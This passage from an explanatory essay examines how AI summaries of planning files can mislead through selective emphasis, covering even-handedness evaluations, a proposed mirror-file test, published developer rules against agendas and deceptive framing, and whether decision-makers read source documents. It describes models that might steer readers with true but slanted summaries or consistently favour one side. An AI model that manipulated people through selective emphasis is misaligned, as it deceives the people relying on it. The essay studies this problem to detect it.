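GPT-5 looks unreliable in one column and nearly even-handed in the other. A debating club and a council would want different columns, but neither measures quite what a council needs, because the person reading a summary sees only one text of the pair. Anthropic also measured how often a single response acknowledged opposing views, which was 46 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 28 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model can therefore treat both sides equally by giving each a one-sided essay. Anthropic was testing its own products and used one of them as the main grader, although it reported similar results with a grader from OpenAI.

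A consistent model may also be slanted. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well even if many people find its values undesirable. A model that favored developers in every planning dispute, whatever the wording of the prompt, would get a perfect score. More consistency would only have made the liberal lean of GPT-4o's historical summaries steadier.

A better test for a summarizer would keep the request the same and change the file. Take the file with ten considerations, whose total is −3, and write a mirror image in which every reason for the plan becomes an equally weighty reason against it, and vice versa, so that the total is +3. A faithful summarizer should lead the decider to reject the first plan and approve the second. One biased toward development would lead to approval both times. Real files are difficult to mirror because considerations such as jobs and birds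 can't be swapped neatly, but invented files would be enough for testing. The test would cover the choice of considerations, which both existing tests largely miss.

### Written rules against selective emphasis

Some developers have published rules on this subject. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has included a section called "Don't have an agenda" since February 2025. It forbids models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by concealing relevant facts or through "selective emphasis". The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar honesty rule, which forbids Claude to create false impressions, including through technically true statements, deceptive framing or selective emphasis.

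Unlike a ban on lying, these rules cover summaries that mislead with true statements. But they are harder to apply, because every summary emphasizes some things over others. To call an emphasis misleading, someone has to know what impression the full file would have given, and people who weigh the considerations differently may disagree about that in good faith.

OpenAI's rule against an agenda applies to the model's own agenda, but many slanted summaries will come from the client's, since the client that commissions a summary also writes the instructions. Other rules may limit what a client can ask for, but it can still slant a summary a great deal with requests that sound innocent, such as "focus on the economic case". The client can also generate many honest summaries and publish the one it likes best, without the model breaking any rule.

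A rule does not show how a model behaves. Asking Llama-3-8B for neutral summaries, for example, hardly helped. Training a model on a rule may well work better than mentioning the rule in a prompt, but only tests can establish that. Publishing the rule does give outsiders a standard to hold the company to. A council could also publish which model it used, the exact instructions, and how many drafts it produced. An opponent could then run the same instructions twenty times and see whether the published summary looks typical.

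### Opening the file

Giving deciders the full source is the only one of these remedies that lets them find which considerations the summarizer left out. It also lets them see the original wording. It works only if someone looks at the source, and evidence from other settings suggests that people often don't.

The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits and on a source cited in the summary in only 1 percent. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of search that produce a summary, since a simple question may need no further reading.

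People read contracts even less often. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 households' visits to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to have read much. A council member deciding on a wetland has more reason to read than someone buying software, but nobody seems to have measured how often officials open the material behind an AI-written summary.

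A few readers can protect a group if they report what they find. If each of nine council members has a 10 percent chance of opening the file, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one opens it is about 61 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, the group's chance falls to under 9 percent. In an electorate of a million, a thousand people will read the file if only one in a thousand does, and journalists and campaigners will be among them. A summarizer who expects people to read the file also has more to lose by leaving out a serious objection.

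Council members could read a random sample of the file instead of all of it. A member who reads 50 of 500 pages, chosen at random, has a one in ten chance of finding an objection that appears on a single page, and about a two in three chance of finding one that appears on ten scattered pages. The council could instead assign the whole file to one member, who would tell the others what the summary had missed. That member would become a second summarizer and face the same choices about emphasis as the first, so it would be sensible to pick someone inclined to disagree with whoever wrote the original.

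Someone also has to write the file. If the planning office never asked for a groundwater study, even a person who reads the whole file won't find one there, nor will they find a plan that nobody drew up.
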